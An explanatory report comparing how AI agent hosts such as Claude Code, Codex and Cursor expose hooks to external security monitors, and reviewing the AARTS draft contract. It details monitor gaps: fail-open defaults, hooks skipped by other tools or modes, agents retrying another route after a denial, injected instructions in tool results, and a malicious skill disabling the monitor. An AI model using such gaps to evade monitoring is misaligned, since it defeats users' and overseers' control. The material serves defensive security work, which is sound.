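# Shared standards for what AI agent hosts must expose to external security monitors

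## How agent hosts and external monitors work together

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model only produces text, which can include requests to run a shell command, change a file or fetch a web page. A separate program, the agent host, carries out these requests and returns the results to the model, which can then make further requests. Some hosts are coding assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Others are frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph, or orchestrators that run several agents at once.

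An external monitor is a security component, usually from another vendor, that receives events from the host and may respond with a decision. Part of the demand for these monitors arose because the older safeguard, asking the user before each risky step, is weak. Users approve 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic data cited by Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author works at the agent-security vendor Zenity. But a monitor that relies on the host receives only the information the host reports, and it can stop an action only where the host allows it to intervene. Hosts differ in what they report and where they allow intervention, so several groups are trying to write a shared standard.

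### One pass through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Before that request arrives, the host has already started the session, read its configuration, loaded any plugins and connected to external tool servers. It then assembles a prompt. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the Codex prompt contains standing instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox, the user's own standing instructions, the working directory and finally the new message.

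The host sends all this to the model, which returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls. Here it returns a call to run `npm test`. The host runs the command, adds the output (three failures) to the prompt and calls the model again. The model calls tools to read two files, then to edit one and rerun the tests. The loop ends when the model returns text with no tool call, and the user can then continue or end the session.

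Each new model call includes the conversation history, until the host has to compress it to fit the model's limit. So a malicious instruction that enters through one tool result can still be in the model's input many steps later.

Even basic terms such as "turn" have no agreed definition. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the final answer as one turn, while Anthropic's guide counts each round of tool calls separately, which gives four turns in this example. A monitor that groups events by turn would group them differently on the two hosts.

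Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty points at which Claude Code can notify outside code. The points on the main path show where a monitor could observe the agent and where it could stop an action.

| Moment in the loop | Claude Code event | What outside code can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Session start | `SessionStart` | Nothing; it can add information for the model |
| User input | `UserPromptSubmit` | The prompt, before it reaches the model |
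| Prompt assembly | `InstructionsLoaded`, when an instruction file enters the prompt | Nothing |
| Model response | `MessageDisplay` | Nothing; it can change the text on screen only |
| Tool call | `PreToolUse` | The call, before it runs |
| Tool result | `PostToolUse` | Not the call, which has run; it can replace the result |
| Next model call | `PostToolBatch` | The loop, before the model sees the new results |
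| Session end | `SessionEnd` | Nothing |

The tool call matters most because it is the monitor's last chance to block an action before the agent changes anything outside the conversation. The rows below it are still useful. For example, replacing a tool result cannot undo a deletion, but it can keep a web page with malicious instructions from reaching the model.

Some tools are outside the host, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to reach them. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host that runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers that offer tools or data. The MCP documentation makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements.

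Many hosts already use MCP, so a monitor can read their traffic in a common format, but it sees only calls to MCP servers and misses commands run in a host's built-in shell. The July 2026 version of the protocol also has no sessions, so the monitor would need another way to group requests that belong to the same task.

### How a hook works

A hook is a handler that the host runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. Anthropic's reference gives the example of a user who wants to prevent destructive deletions. The user writes a short script and registers it for `PreToolUse`, filtered to run only on shell commands that use `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files. The model then calls the shell tool with `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which would delete a whole directory without a confirmation prompt.

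1. The host has a pending tool call and fires the `PreToolUse` event.
2. It compares the tool and the command with the filter. They match. Had the command been `npm test`, the script would never have started.
3. The host starts the script and passes it a structured record in JSON, a standard text format for data. The record includes the session's identifier, the working directory, the permission mode, the name of the tool and the full command.
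4. The host waits, for up to ten minutes by default. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints a reply with the decision "deny" and a reason.
5. The host reads the reply, drops the call and shows the model the reason.

A vendor's monitor can take the place of a local script, because the host can send the record to a web address instead. The reply can block the call, pass the decision to the user, or change the command before it runs. If a script finishes normally and prints nothing, the host treats that as no decision and continues to its ordinary permission checks.

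Anthropic notes that the model typically tries a different approach after a denial. That approach may avoid the hook. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the pre-tool hook in Codex as a guardrail rather than a complete boundary, because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. Monitoring is also limited because the record contains the text of the command, which may reveal little about its effects. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's test script contains.

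### Events that report and events that hold

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates two kinds of event. An observation event reports activity and lets it continue. A decision event comes before an operation and holds it until the monitors have answered. An event sent before a tool call is still only an observation event if the host does not wait for a reply, whatever the event's name. In Claude Code, one setting can determine whether the host waits. A `PreToolUse` script marked `async` runs in the background, so a "deny" it prints does not block the call.

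A monitor can still use reports to raise an alarm, reconstruct an incident or trigger a repair. It needs to distinguish attempts from effects. A blocked deletion should be logged as an attempt, but the files are still there. Ferrando points out that a monitor that treats one forbidden attempt as a permanent violation will reject later requests that are safe.

Holding an action guarantees prevention only under conditions, and Ferrando's proof sets them out:

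- Every effect passes through a decision event.
- Checks and effects happen in strict order, so that the situation cannot change between the check and the act.
- A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

The proof is short and mostly useful as a checklist, because real deployments can break any of its four conditions. For example, a single tool that bypasses the hooks breaks the first.

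### Events, context and enforcement

The security company Gen published a draft contract between hosts and monitors in 2026. *Introducing AARTS* (Křoustek, 2026), which announced the draft, names three things that a standard can specify: when a monitor can make a decision, what data it has for making it, and how the host carries it out. We call these events, context and enforcement.

A shell command shows why a monitor needs all of them. Attackers register package names that language models tend to invent, and fill the packages with software that steals passwords. Suppose an agent is about to run `npm install quick-auth-utils`, using a name that the model invented and an attacker registered.

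If the host sends no event, the monitor's rules never run. If the host sends the event without context, the monitor can't tell from the command whether the user named the package or the model invented it. A list of known malware may not help with a package that appeared that morning, so the monitor has to either block installs in general or let them through. If the host sends both the event and the context but treats the event only as a notification, the package installs even when the monitor correctly decides to block it.

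Křoustek says Gen's engineers met the first two of these gaps in practice. One platform gave them the package name, its source and whether the user had asked for it. Another gave only the command, and a third sent no event. Křoustek does not name the platforms, and Gen stands to benefit if the problem looks serious. The context gap is easy to believe, though, because none of the common fields in Claude Code's hook record records where an instruction came from. The hook record does include the path to a transcript of the conversation, but Anthropic warns that the transcript may not yet contain the newest messages.

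Ferrando directly tested the effect of missing information. In the test workflow, an agent had to get approval for an incident before sending an outside report about it. Approvals happened in LangGraph, and the agent sent reports through MCP. Two monitors, one following approvals and one reading the reports, checked eight scripted requests, six of which were unsafe.

| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
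|---|---|---|
| Events from LangGraph and MCP, labelled by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident labels | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only, labelled by incident | 0 | 2 |

Without the labels, the monitor accepted approval for one incident as approval for another. It refused everything when it lacked the LangGraph events, because it then had no record of any approval. Eight constructed requests can't be used to estimate error rates in real use, and no model chose the actions. The general result behind the test is more certain. If two histories look identical to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor limited to that view can get both right, even with better detection rules.

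### Who decides, who enforces, and what happens when nobody answers

In security engineering, the policy decision point is the component that applies the rules and reaches a verdict, and the enforcement point is where the action can be stopped or changed. In the deletion example, the script is the decision point, and Claude Code enforces its verdict just before the shell command runs. Because the two are separate, one decision point can serve many hosts, and a company can change its rules without changing its agents.

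A monitor's verdict has no effect until the host acts on it. For example, the verdict "ask" means that the user should decide. Gen's draft *AARTS* (2026) requires a host that cannot prompt the user to treat "ask" as "deny". As of May 2026, however, when a pre-tool hook returned "ask", Codex marked the hook as failed and ran the tool call.

Monitors also crash, hang and disappear. When a monitor gives no usable answer, a host that fails open lets the action proceed, while one that fails closed blocks it. Most Claude Code hooks fail open unless someone changes the setting. If a user mistypes the path to the hook script, the agent's command still runs and an error notice appears. The same happens when a script stops with exit code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, and prints no valid reply, because only exit code 2 blocks. With `onFailure` set to "block", the host refuses the action if the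 script is missing, crashes, times out or gives an unreadable reply. This setting doesn't help when a filter is too narrow and the hook never starts, because the host has no failure to detect and the action goes ahead.

### Five proposals

There are five main views on how to deal with the differences between hosts. The first is to have a contract for hosts, like AARTS, under which every host would offer the same hook points, supply the same data and treat verdicts the same way. The second is to standardise portable policies and the requirements for the controllers that apply them, as in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which defines eight points in the agent's work at which a policy can run. The third is to keep the existing hooks and convert between them, as the *Codex CLI Adapter* does by mapping Codex's events to a common set of names. The fourth is to monitor from outside the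 host, at the level of the operating system or the network, because, as NVIDIA argues, a layer that people can reprogram is a poor place for a security guarantee. The fifth and most modest is to agree only on common records and leave blocking to each host. This would build on exports that hosts already provide. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), for example, describes how Claude Code exports its permission decisions and other events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software does.

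## What agent hosts expose today, and the case for translating between them

Gen bases its case for a standard on the invented-package attack. Its monitor could see the attack in full on one host, only as a command on a second, and not at all on a third. A monitor that receives the full report can apply a precise rule, such as blocking any package published this week unless the user named it. Křoustek argues that without a shared contract, vendors have to build a separate integration for each of more than a dozen agent platforms.

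Gen's three hosts are unnamed, but the leading hosts publish their hook formats, so anyone can try the same install against the documentation.

### One install on three hosts

Before an agent runs a shell command such as `npm install quick-auth-utils`, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) can all start a hook and wait for its reply. The table compares their hooks, using documentation from Anthropic (November 2026), Cursor (September) and OpenAI (May).

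| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook events | 33 | 21 | 10 |
| Context sent with the command | Session, working directory, permission mode, transcript path | Conversation, model, working directory, user's email, the model's own comment, transcript path | Session, turn, model, working directory, permission mode, transcript path |
| Replies before a tool call | Allow, deny, ask, rewrite | Allow, deny, rewrite; "ask" on some hooks only | Deny, rewrite |
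| If the hook fails | Call proceeds, unless `onFailure` is "block" | Call proceeds, unless `failClosed` is on | Call proceeds |

On all three, the package name arrives inside the command string. None has a field for whether the user or the model chose it.

Cursor's example of a pre-tool hook is a package install. The record contains the command `npm install`, the directory and the model's comment, "Installing dependencies...". The sample reply changes the command to `npm ci`, which installs only the packages already listed in the project's lock file. That would keep out the invented package, along with any new package the user wanted.

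A monitor can try to recover the missing context by searching the transcript to see whether the user ever typed the package name. This is unreliable because Cursor sends no transcript path if transcripts are off, OpenAI warns that its transcript format may change, and Claude Code's transcript can lag behind the conversation.

Some installs may not produce an event. As of May, the Codex hook caught only simple shell calls, and its coverage of `unified_exec`, a newer way of running commands, was incomplete, so the same command could reach the monitor or bypass it depending on how Codex ran it. Claude Code had a smaller gap of this kind. Until version 2.1.314, a hook registered for the ordinary shell tool did not run on commands the model started through another tool, called Monitor.

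Coverage also depends on where the agent runs. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin with read-only turns to explore the project, and no hooks run during those turns. These agents also can't load hooks from the user's home directory. Claude Code fires the same events in the terminal, the editor and the cloud, but its cloud sessions don't read the user's local settings file either. A company that installs its monitor in each developer's home directory would lose it on both products when work moves to the cloud.

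Agent hosts can use the same term, such as "ask", and still handle it differently. Claude Code responds to "ask" by prompting the user. Cursor does the same for its dedicated shell and MCP hooks, but its general pre-tool hook accepts "ask" without enforcing it. When an agent tries to start a subagent, Cursor treats "ask" as "deny". As of May, Codex reported an error and ran the call anyway.

Even within one product, a failed hook may block a call or allow it. In Claude Code, a hook script that crashes normally lets the call through, but on Windows it can block the call if Git Bash is missing. A hook that calls an MCP tool blocks the call if Claude Code cannot read the tool's response, but allows it if the tool's server is disconnected. Hooks can also be skipped without having failed. When someone changes a hook's definition, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again, unless an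 administrator manages the hook.

#### Copilot and agent frameworks

GitHub Copilot's extension for the VS Code editor and its command-line tool use incompatible hook formats, so Checkmarx (2026), an application-security company that publishes a hook library, treats them as separate hosts. The extension calls its shell tool `runTerminalCommand` and expects a rewritten command in the `updatedInput` field. The command-line tool uses `bash` and `modifiedArgs`. Both let a hook deny a tool call. However, the command-line tool ignores a hook's reply to a new user prompt, so a monitor can log the prompt but not stop it.

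In an agent framework, the hook is usually a function inside the developer's program. Snowflake, for example, offers a toolkit for building on its Cortex Code agent. The developer passes in functions when creating a session, and the toolkit calls them at events with familiar names such as `PreToolUse`. Each function can allow, block or modify the operation. This gives a monitor much the same control as a hook in Claude Code, but a security vendor cannot add it from outside, so the application's developer has to include it.

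Frameworks may also handle hook failures differently. If a hook function in the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, times out, the call is blocked. Claude Code's hook scripts fail open by default, meaning the call goes ahead. For user prompts, Anthropic explains the stricter rule by noting that the function may be acting as a policy gate. A monitor vendor therefore can't assume that one company's products share a default.

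#### How quickly the hooks change

These comparisons go out of date quickly. An earlier version of OpenAI's page described hooks as experimental and listed five events, and only shell commands could trigger the pre-tool hook. By May 2026, Codex had ten events, and the pre-tool hook also covered file edits and MCP calls. By August, according to *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026), Codex also had background hooks and hooks that call MCP tools. Cursor had six events in the beta that Chacon described in *Deep Dive into the new Cursor Hooks*, and it now has 21.

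Hosts are exposing more to monitors without a shared standard, and any specification written in early 2026 would have needed revising to keep up with them. A monitor that worked correctly in the spring may have missed half of what a host could report by the autumn.

### Coverage across more hosts

The widest public comparison of hooks comes from *agentseam*, an open-source Python library that translates between hosts. Its matrix covers 27 coding agents and 13 events. The maintainers checked the rows between 26 August and 13 October 2026.

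| Grade | Meaning | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | The library has nothing it can control | 229 |
| Detect | The library can observe the event only after the fact | 74 |
| Best-effort | The host blocks, but lets the action proceed if the hook fails | 46 |
| Enforceable | The host blocks, and an administrator can make it fail closed | 2 |
| Enforced | The host blocks, and fails closed by default | 0 |

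The 229 cells marked "none" make the hosts look more closed than they are. Two agents, aider and Zed, have no hooks. Another eight are marked "none" because *agentseam* has no adapter for them, but some of those do have hooks. For example, it has no adapter for the Copilot command-line tool or OpenCode, yet Checkmarx's library can block tool calls in the Copilot tool, and *agenthooks* (2026), a library from the developer-tools company Speakeasy, supports OpenCode.

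If those ten agents score "none" at all 13 events, they account for 130 of the 229 "none" cells. The 17 agents with adapters would then have 221 cells: 99 where the library can do nothing, 74 where it can only observe and 48 where it can block. A "detect" score is not always a defect, because there is nothing left to stop when a session ends or a command has already run.

Of the 27 agents, 17 let a hook block a tool call before it runs. The matrix rates this blocking "enforceable" in Cursor and "best-effort" in the other 16.

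Most of these grades rest on what vendors say about their own products, so a documented hook could earn a grade even if it doesn't work. The maintainers tested Claude Code fully in live use, and Codex, Cursor and the VS Code version of Copilot in part. For Gemini CLI, they read Google's source code. The grades for the other twelve agents that can block a call rest on vendor documentation or a third party's installation.

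Some grades are probably too low. The live run of Claude Code on 7 September probably predates the `onFailure` setting, which was added in version 2.1.295. Soldani dates version 2.1.246 to 26 August and version 2.1.322 to 12 November. With the setting, Claude Code fits the definition of "enforceable". The matrix also grades goose and Mistral Vibe as "best-effort", even though it records that users can configure what happens on failure. This may be because the library caps each grade by the strength of its evidence. The finding that no host is "enforced" looks more reliable, since Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all normally let the action proceed after a failure.

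#### What protection hosts have of their own

A monitor matters less if the host already protects itself. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 coding-agent hosts for ten built-in mechanisms, including network isolation, lists of allowed or forbidden commands, limits on file paths, filters for malicious instructions, and audit logs.

The researchers started with 56 candidate hosts, which they found through GitHub, vendor material and security disclosures. They dropped 16, mainly because these lacked an agent that can run code or enough public material to assess. Open-source projects also needed at least 1,000 GitHub stars and some maintenance in the past year. That left 27 hosts classed as open-source and 13 as closed-source, with a cutoff of 31 August 2026. Human researchers and language models then rated the hosts independently.

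Of the 400 combinations of host and mechanism, 205 were confirmed, 83 were found absent and 112 could not be settled. About half of the confirmed mechanisms are opt-in, so a user who keeps the default settings does not get them.

The 205 confirmed cells are not a count of protections, because one of the ten mechanisms, auto-approve, removes confirmation prompts and so adds risk. The survey also examined what hosts do themselves, and its ten mechanisms don't include hooks for outside monitors, so a host could score well and still give a monitor no access.

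The unresolved cells matter more for a shared standard. In more than a quarter of cases, the researchers could not establish whether a host had a basic security mechanism, and a company choosing a monitor would probably do no better. The gaps were larger for closed-source products, but the researchers counted Claude Code as open because they had an unofficial copy of its source code, recovered from a published package. Their "open" and "closed" labels therefore reflect whether they could read a host's code.

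### Convergence without a standard

Hosts may become similar enough on their own. *The Agent Hook Convergence*, an article on a blog about Codex, compares Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Kiro and OpenCode. All five have one event before a tool call and another after it. Four start an outside program, pass it a JSON record and read its exit code, while OpenCode uses plugins. No standards body required any of this. According to the article, separate teams arrived at the same approach because there are few workable ways to control an agent loop.

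If that is right, the remaining differences are mostly in spelling, such as `tool_name` in one host and `toolName` in another. The article estimates that a function of fewer than twenty lines could reconcile the records of the four hosts that use JSON. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, makes a similar point by showing three versions of a hook that blocks `rm -rf`, one each for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It calls their configuration "largely identical", though the field names and replies differ.

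However, much of the similarity comes from copying. Cursor can load Claude Code's hooks, and it blocks on exit code 2 to match Claude Code. Codex sets environment variables that contain Claude's name so that existing plugins work, and *Codex CLI Adapter* notes that Codex shares Claude's reply format. xAI's Grok reads Claude Code's and Cursor's hook files and automatically converts Claude's tool names.

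This weakens the claim that the problem allows only one design. But it strengthens the practical case against a formal standard, because Claude Code's format is becoming a shared format anyway. Hosts that copy it let users who switch bring their existing hooks, a commercial incentive that no standards committee can offer.

But a host can copy the format without the behaviour. In May 2026, Claude Code ran hooks marked `async` in the background, while Codex accepted the setting but skipped the hooks. Codex also skipped hooks that call a language model for a verdict, though Claude Code runs them. In both cases the configuration file looks valid, so the user might reasonably think the monitor is working.

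The convergence article shows how easy such errors are to make. It reports that Claude Code doesn't use exit code 2 to block and that only Codex has events for subagents, but Anthropic's current documentation contradicts both claims. An adapter built on that comparison would leave Claude Code's subagents unmonitored. The article also warns that each host's hooks can drift without a formal specification, and calls for a shared schema.

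### How one handler serves many hosts

Adapter libraries already let vendors use this rough similarity. For example, a developer using Checkmarx's library can write a single handler that returns "deny" for any shell command containing `rm -rf`. The installer then registers the program in each host's configuration file, except for VS Code, which needs manual setup because the extension keeps its hooks in each project.

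When Cursor is about to run a command, it starts the program with a label identifying the event. The library decodes Cursor's record, builds a common event from it and calls the handler. If the handler returns "deny", the library converts that into the reply Cursor expects. On Windsurf, another editor with an agent, the library converts the same verdict into exit code 2, because Windsurf reads no other reply.

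Checkmarx covers seven hosts this way, Speakeasy six and *agentseam* 17. The three libraries are open-source and together cover 19 different products. Translation is a good option for a vendor that wants to stop known destructive commands before they run, because it works now and needs no negotiation with the hosts, whereas a contract helps only after hosts implement it. Tests are still needed to show whether one rule gives the same result on every host.

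The libraries also show that "a thin adapter" takes more work than the phrase suggests. Speakeasy's numbered list of host quirks has more than thirty entries. One is that Cursor can report the same tool call twice. *Cursor Adapter*, another library's documentation, shows how this can happen. Cursor has a general pre-tool event and a specific one for shell commands, and the library translates both to the same common event. Without a correction, a monitor could count one command as two.

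Adapters also depend on formats that the host can change at any time. If Checkmarx's library can't parse a record, it lets the action proceed, and the company warns that a format change could silently disable the check. *agentseam* instead blocks any tool call whose record it does not recognise. That is safer for the user's files, but a host update could then stop the agent from working.

Even developers who write adapters disagree about what a host offers. *agentseam* lists Windsurf as having no event for file writes, while Checkmarx's library registers handlers for two, one before the write and one after. The two may describe different versions of Windsurf, since Checkmarx published its release in July and *agentseam* checked its Windsurf row in late August. A customer can't tell from the libraries alone which is right.

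The two libraries also handle verdicts differently. If a handler returns "ask" at a point where the host can't ask the user, *agentseam* blocks the call. Speakeasy's library returns no decision by default, which leaves the call to the host's ordinary permission check and may let it run. A developer can change this default, but the same handler can still produce opposite results under two libraries that are both supposed to make it work on any host.

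### What an adapter cannot supply

Adapters are more limited where the host has no hook for an action. Zed and aider have no hooks at all, so no adapter can place a monitor inside them. As of May, Codex's pre-tool hook did not cover web searches, so an adapter could not have stopped one.

A host may also skip an event in one mode. Cursor and Kimi Code don't fire the event for a new user prompt in their print modes, which run without the usual interactive interface. Speakeasy's library works around this by looking for the prompt in the session's files when the next event arrives and creating a substitute event. The substitute is useful for an audit log, but the model has already read the prompt by then, so the library discards any verdict on it. The developer can still record that the prompt was dangerous and deny the tool call that follows, but if the model answers only in text, there is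 no tool call to deny.

Besides hooks, many hosts have a settings file of permission rules, which allow or forbid actions without running an outside program. *agentseam* can translate simple rules into these files, but the files work in different ways. Claude Code has an ordered list of rules, Gemini CLI has lists of allowed tools, and Codex runs a small program that checks how a command begins. VS Code has a list of commands it may approve automatically.

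Suppose a company wants to forbid `curl`, a program that transfers data over the network. Claude Code can do this with a deny rule. In VS Code's list, the company can only switch off automatic approval for `curl`, so a person can still approve the command. *agentseam* therefore leaves the rule out, gives the reason and exits with an error, so a company that runs the translation in its automated checks will notice. The company could instead deny `curl` with a Copilot hook, but according to *agentseam* that hook fails open, so the ban would not apply whenever the hook crashed.

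The third difficulty is that only some hosts let a monitor rewrite a command. For example, a monitor may want to remove a password and let the rest of the command run. Claude Code and Codex allow this. Cline and Factory Droid don't, so *agentseam* blocks the command there. The password is safe in either case, but the task finishes on some hosts and stops on others.

Gemini CLI accepts rewrites but merges the new arguments into the old ones. If a tool call contains a file name and an upload address, and the monitor returns only the file name to remove the address, the merged call still contains the address. Speakeasy's library reports an error when a rewrite drops an argument, because if it passed the rewrite on, the monitor would wrongly treat the upload as prevented. Claude Code ignores a rewrite when it comes from a hook registered only for the shell tool and the command came through the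 Monitor tool.

Missing context is harder to work around, though some of it exists elsewhere on the machine. For example, when a host reports an MCP call without the server's address, Speakeasy's library looks the server up in the host's configuration files. It marks the result as advisory because the files can be ambiguous or out of date.

There is no such file for the invented package. To decide whether `quick-auth-utils` came from the user, a web page or the model, a monitor needs a record of the source of each piece of text in the prompt. The host could keep that record because it assembles the prompt. An adapter receives only the finished command and, at best, a transcript to search. If the user pasted a web page that mentions the package, the adapter will find the name in the user's message and may wrongly report that the user asked for it.

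## The case for a contract that every host implements

Supporters of a host contract argue that a standard has to bind the hosts themselves, because only the host, not an adapter, can report what an agent is doing and why.

Gen Digital argues for software that runs alongside the agent, using the example of a file deletion. The same command could be ordinary work or a hijacked agent's attempt to hide evidence. A monitor can tell the two apart only if it has access to the prompt history, a record of which files the agent has already changed and the order of its earlier actions.

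The claim about what the agent is doing mostly holds. The operating system can record that `npm` started, and a network monitor can record the download, but the host is the program that assembles the prompt and reads the model's reply. The claim about why the agent is doing it is weaker. A host can record where it got each piece of text in the prompt, but not which piece led the model to its choice. If the user and a web page both mention `quick-auth-utils`, the host can only report that both did. A contract can therefore give a monitor better evidence about where an instruction came from, but that evidence won't always be enough to identify the source.

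Adapters can already convert one format into another, so hosts don't necessarily need a single format. The stronger reason for a contract is to set a minimum: events that every host must send, facts it must include and replies it must obey. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, adds that an agent may start in a code editor, call an MCP server, run in a build system and write to a cloud application, while each vendor's controls cover only its own product. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, which sells such controls and helped found the Agent Control Standard.

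That standard and AARTS are the two main attempts to write the contract.

### How AARTS divides the work

Gen published its draft on GitHub as version 0.1, dated 24 February 2026, and this appears to be the only version so far. Under the draft, the host sends events at fixed hook points to a security engine, Gen's term for an external monitor. The engine evaluates the events, and the host carries out the verdicts. An adapter sits between the host and the engine. Křoustek argues for keeping detection out of the host because host makers would otherwise add superficial "checkbox security", and because an engine that depends on one host's internals can't be moved to another.

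Every event starts with the same envelope, which contains the hook point, session, time, host and AARTS version. The host then adds any groups of fields the hook point requires. *AARTS* calls these groups extensions.

- **Turn** identifies the turn. The draft counts one turn per user interaction, as Bolin does for Codex, so the test-fixing example would be one turn on every host.
- **Tool** gives the tool's name, its full input and a list of "artifacts", which are items such as web addresses, file paths and package names.
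- **Trust source** records whether a plugin, skill or MCP server came from an administrator, the project, the user or a marketplace.
- **Modification** contains a piece of text before and after a change, with a list of the hooks that handled it.
- **Provenance** records whether a hook altered the user's prompt, which skill is active and whether a sub-agent is acting.

The draft also sorts tools into twelve categories, plus "other". Claude Code's `Bash` and Cursor's `terminal` both become `shell`, so a vendor can write one rule for shell commands and use it on both hosts.

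### The package install as an AARTS event

If the agent were about to install the invented package, `quick-auth-utils`, a host that follows the draft would send a `PreToolUse` event like this one. The draft doesn't specify whether the extensions' fields belong at the top level, as here, or in their own groups.

```json
{
  "hook_point": "PreToolUse",
  "session_id": "session-4821",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-05T10:12:07Z",
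  "host_id": "example-host",
  "aarts_version": "0.1",
  "turn_id": "turn-3",
  "tool_name": "package_install",
  "tool_name_native": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "npm install quick-auth-utils" },
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "type": "package",
      "value": "quick-auth-utils",
      "source_field": "tool_input.command"
    }
  ],
  "source_prompt_modified": false,
  "is_sub_agent": false
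}
```

The engine looks the package up, finds that it appeared that morning and replies:

```json
{
  "decision": "deny",
  "category": "supply_chain",
  "severity": "critical",
  "confidence": 0.9,
  "source": "reputation_check",
  "artifacts": ["quick-auth-utils"],
  "reasons": ["This package is one day old and the user did not name it."]
}
```

The host must then block the install and show the user the reason. The decision, category, severity and source fields are mandatory. The others help the host explain the verdict and the security team review it later.

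However, the `PreToolUse` event has no field showing that the user did not name the package, which Křoustek presents as central to catching the attack. The engine has to work this out from earlier events.

| Fact the monitor needs | Field that supplies it | Obligation on the host |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is installing a package | `tool_name` | Mandatory |
| Which package | `artifacts`, or the command in `tool_input` | Mandatory |
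| A hook changed the user's prompt | `source_prompt_modified` | Recommended |
| The user named the package | None; the engine can search `user_input` from an earlier `PreLLMRequest` event | Recommended |
| A web page or file named it | None; the engine can search `context_injections` from the same event | Recommended |
| The package is new | None; the engine asks the package registry | None |

If the name appears in neither the user's words nor any other text in the prompt, the model probably invented it. This works better than searching a transcript, because the host must send the engine the whole prompt before the model sees it and can label each piece of text with its source. But the draft only recommends the labels, so a host can comply and still send the prompt as one long string, leaving the engine to search unlabelled text again.

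### Checks before and between tool calls

Most of the draft's hook points cover events other than tool calls. Hooks such as `PreLLMRequest`, `PreSkillLoad` and `PostCompact` show why Gen wanted more than a check on each command.

`PreLLMRequest` fires after the host assembles the prompt and before it sends it to the model. By the time a tool call arrives, a malicious instruction may already have shaped the agent's plan, and each step of that plan may look harmless. At this earlier point, an engine can detect the instruction itself, or detect that the company's safety rules are no longer in the prompt. But the engine has to accept the whole prompt, reject it or ask the user, because the draft defines no way to remove one passage and let the rest through.

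`PreSkillLoad` fires before the host loads a skill, a file of instructions that can also register its own hooks. A marketplace skill advertised as a code formatter might install a hook that turns the monitor off. The host sends the engine the skill's metadata, declared hooks and trust source. The engine can refuse the skill or return `strip_hooks`, an instruction to load the text and discard the hooks.

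Křoustek writes that the engine can also check at this point whether a skill is signed, but the event has no field for a signature. The closest field is an optional hash, a short fingerprint, of the skill's definition file. Corrons (2026), in *Leading the Way for AI Agent Safety*, points out that a skill is a whole directory, with scripts and templates alongside the definition file. An attacker could change a script without changing the definition file's hash. Gen's separate Skill IDs proposal would detect that change by hashing every file, sorting the hashes and hashing the sorted list. The AARTS draft has no field for a Skill ID either.

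`PostCompact` deals with a problem in long sessions. When a conversation nears the model's limit, the host compresses it and may lose the user's instruction never to run code from untrusted sources, or the record that the engine blocked a download from a malicious site an hour earlier. The model might then try the download again.

After the host shortens the conversation, it sends the engine both versions. The engine can approve the shortened version and add a note, such as a list of earlier denials. It can also reject it, in which case the host must go back to the full conversation. That conversation was already close to the limit, and the draft does not explain how the agent should continue if the engine keeps rejecting the shortened version.

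### Three levels of conformance

Gen does not expect hosts to build all of this at once. The draft has three levels, and each includes the one before.

| Level | Hook points | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | Session start, and tool calls for shell commands, file writes and edits, web requests, MCP calls and package installs |
| Standard | 8 | Plugin and skill loading, processed user input, the assembled prompt, tool results, the user's answers to "ask", and all tool categories |
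| Comprehensive | 20 | Raw user input, model responses, changes to tool input, sub-agents, MCP connections, memory, compaction, final output and session end |

A host that reaches only Basic cannot support the rule about invented packages, because it doesn't have to send either the prompt or the user's message. Its engine must again judge the package by name alone. Basic also leaves out code execution, so an agent that installed the package from a Python notebook might not trigger an event.

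Each hook point also has a blocking mode. At 13 of the 20, the host must wait for the verdict and enforce it. At another five, including session start and tool results, it must do the same but may continue with a warning if the engine takes too long. The other two, session end and the user's answer to an "ask", are notifications only.

On a strict reading, even Claude Code falls short of the Basic level. Its tool-call hook can block the call, but its session-start hook can only add information for the model, and the draft calls for hosts to enforce denials at session start too. Anthropic could close that gap easily. The Standard level would take more work, because none of the events on Claude Code's main path exposes the assembled prompt to a monitor.

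### Where two compliant hosts could still differ

A contract is meant to let one engine work the same way on every host, so an ambiguity matters if two host developers can interpret it differently and both claim to comply. The AARTS draft has several such ambiguities.

The clearest conflict concerns artifacts. The tool extension requires the host to supply a list of artifacts taken from the tool's input. A later section makes extraction the engine's responsibility and "not the host's", to keep hosts simple. One host could therefore parse the install command and list `quick-auth-utils`, while another could send an empty list and leave the parsing to the engine. An engine that checks only the list would catch the attack on the first host and miss it on the second.

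Křoustek's announcement treats extraction as part of the adapter's job, which suggests a third answer. Until Gen settles the matter, an engine should parse the raw command itself and use the list only as a hint. That works, but vendors would still have to write parsing code that the list might have made unnecessary.

The tool categories raise a similar problem. Most hosts have no separate tool for installing packages, so the agent runs a command such as `npm install` in a shell. Classifying that call as `package_install` requires reading the command, and an adapter that translates only tool names would label it `shell`. A command that installs a package and then runs a downloaded script fits both categories, but the field holds only one.

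The label a host gives an action can decide whether the action goes ahead. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the engine may return a list of permitted categories, and the host then blocks everything else without consulting the engine. If the list includes `shell` but not `package_install`, a host that labels the sub-agent's package install `shell` would allow it, while a host that labels it `package_install` would block it.

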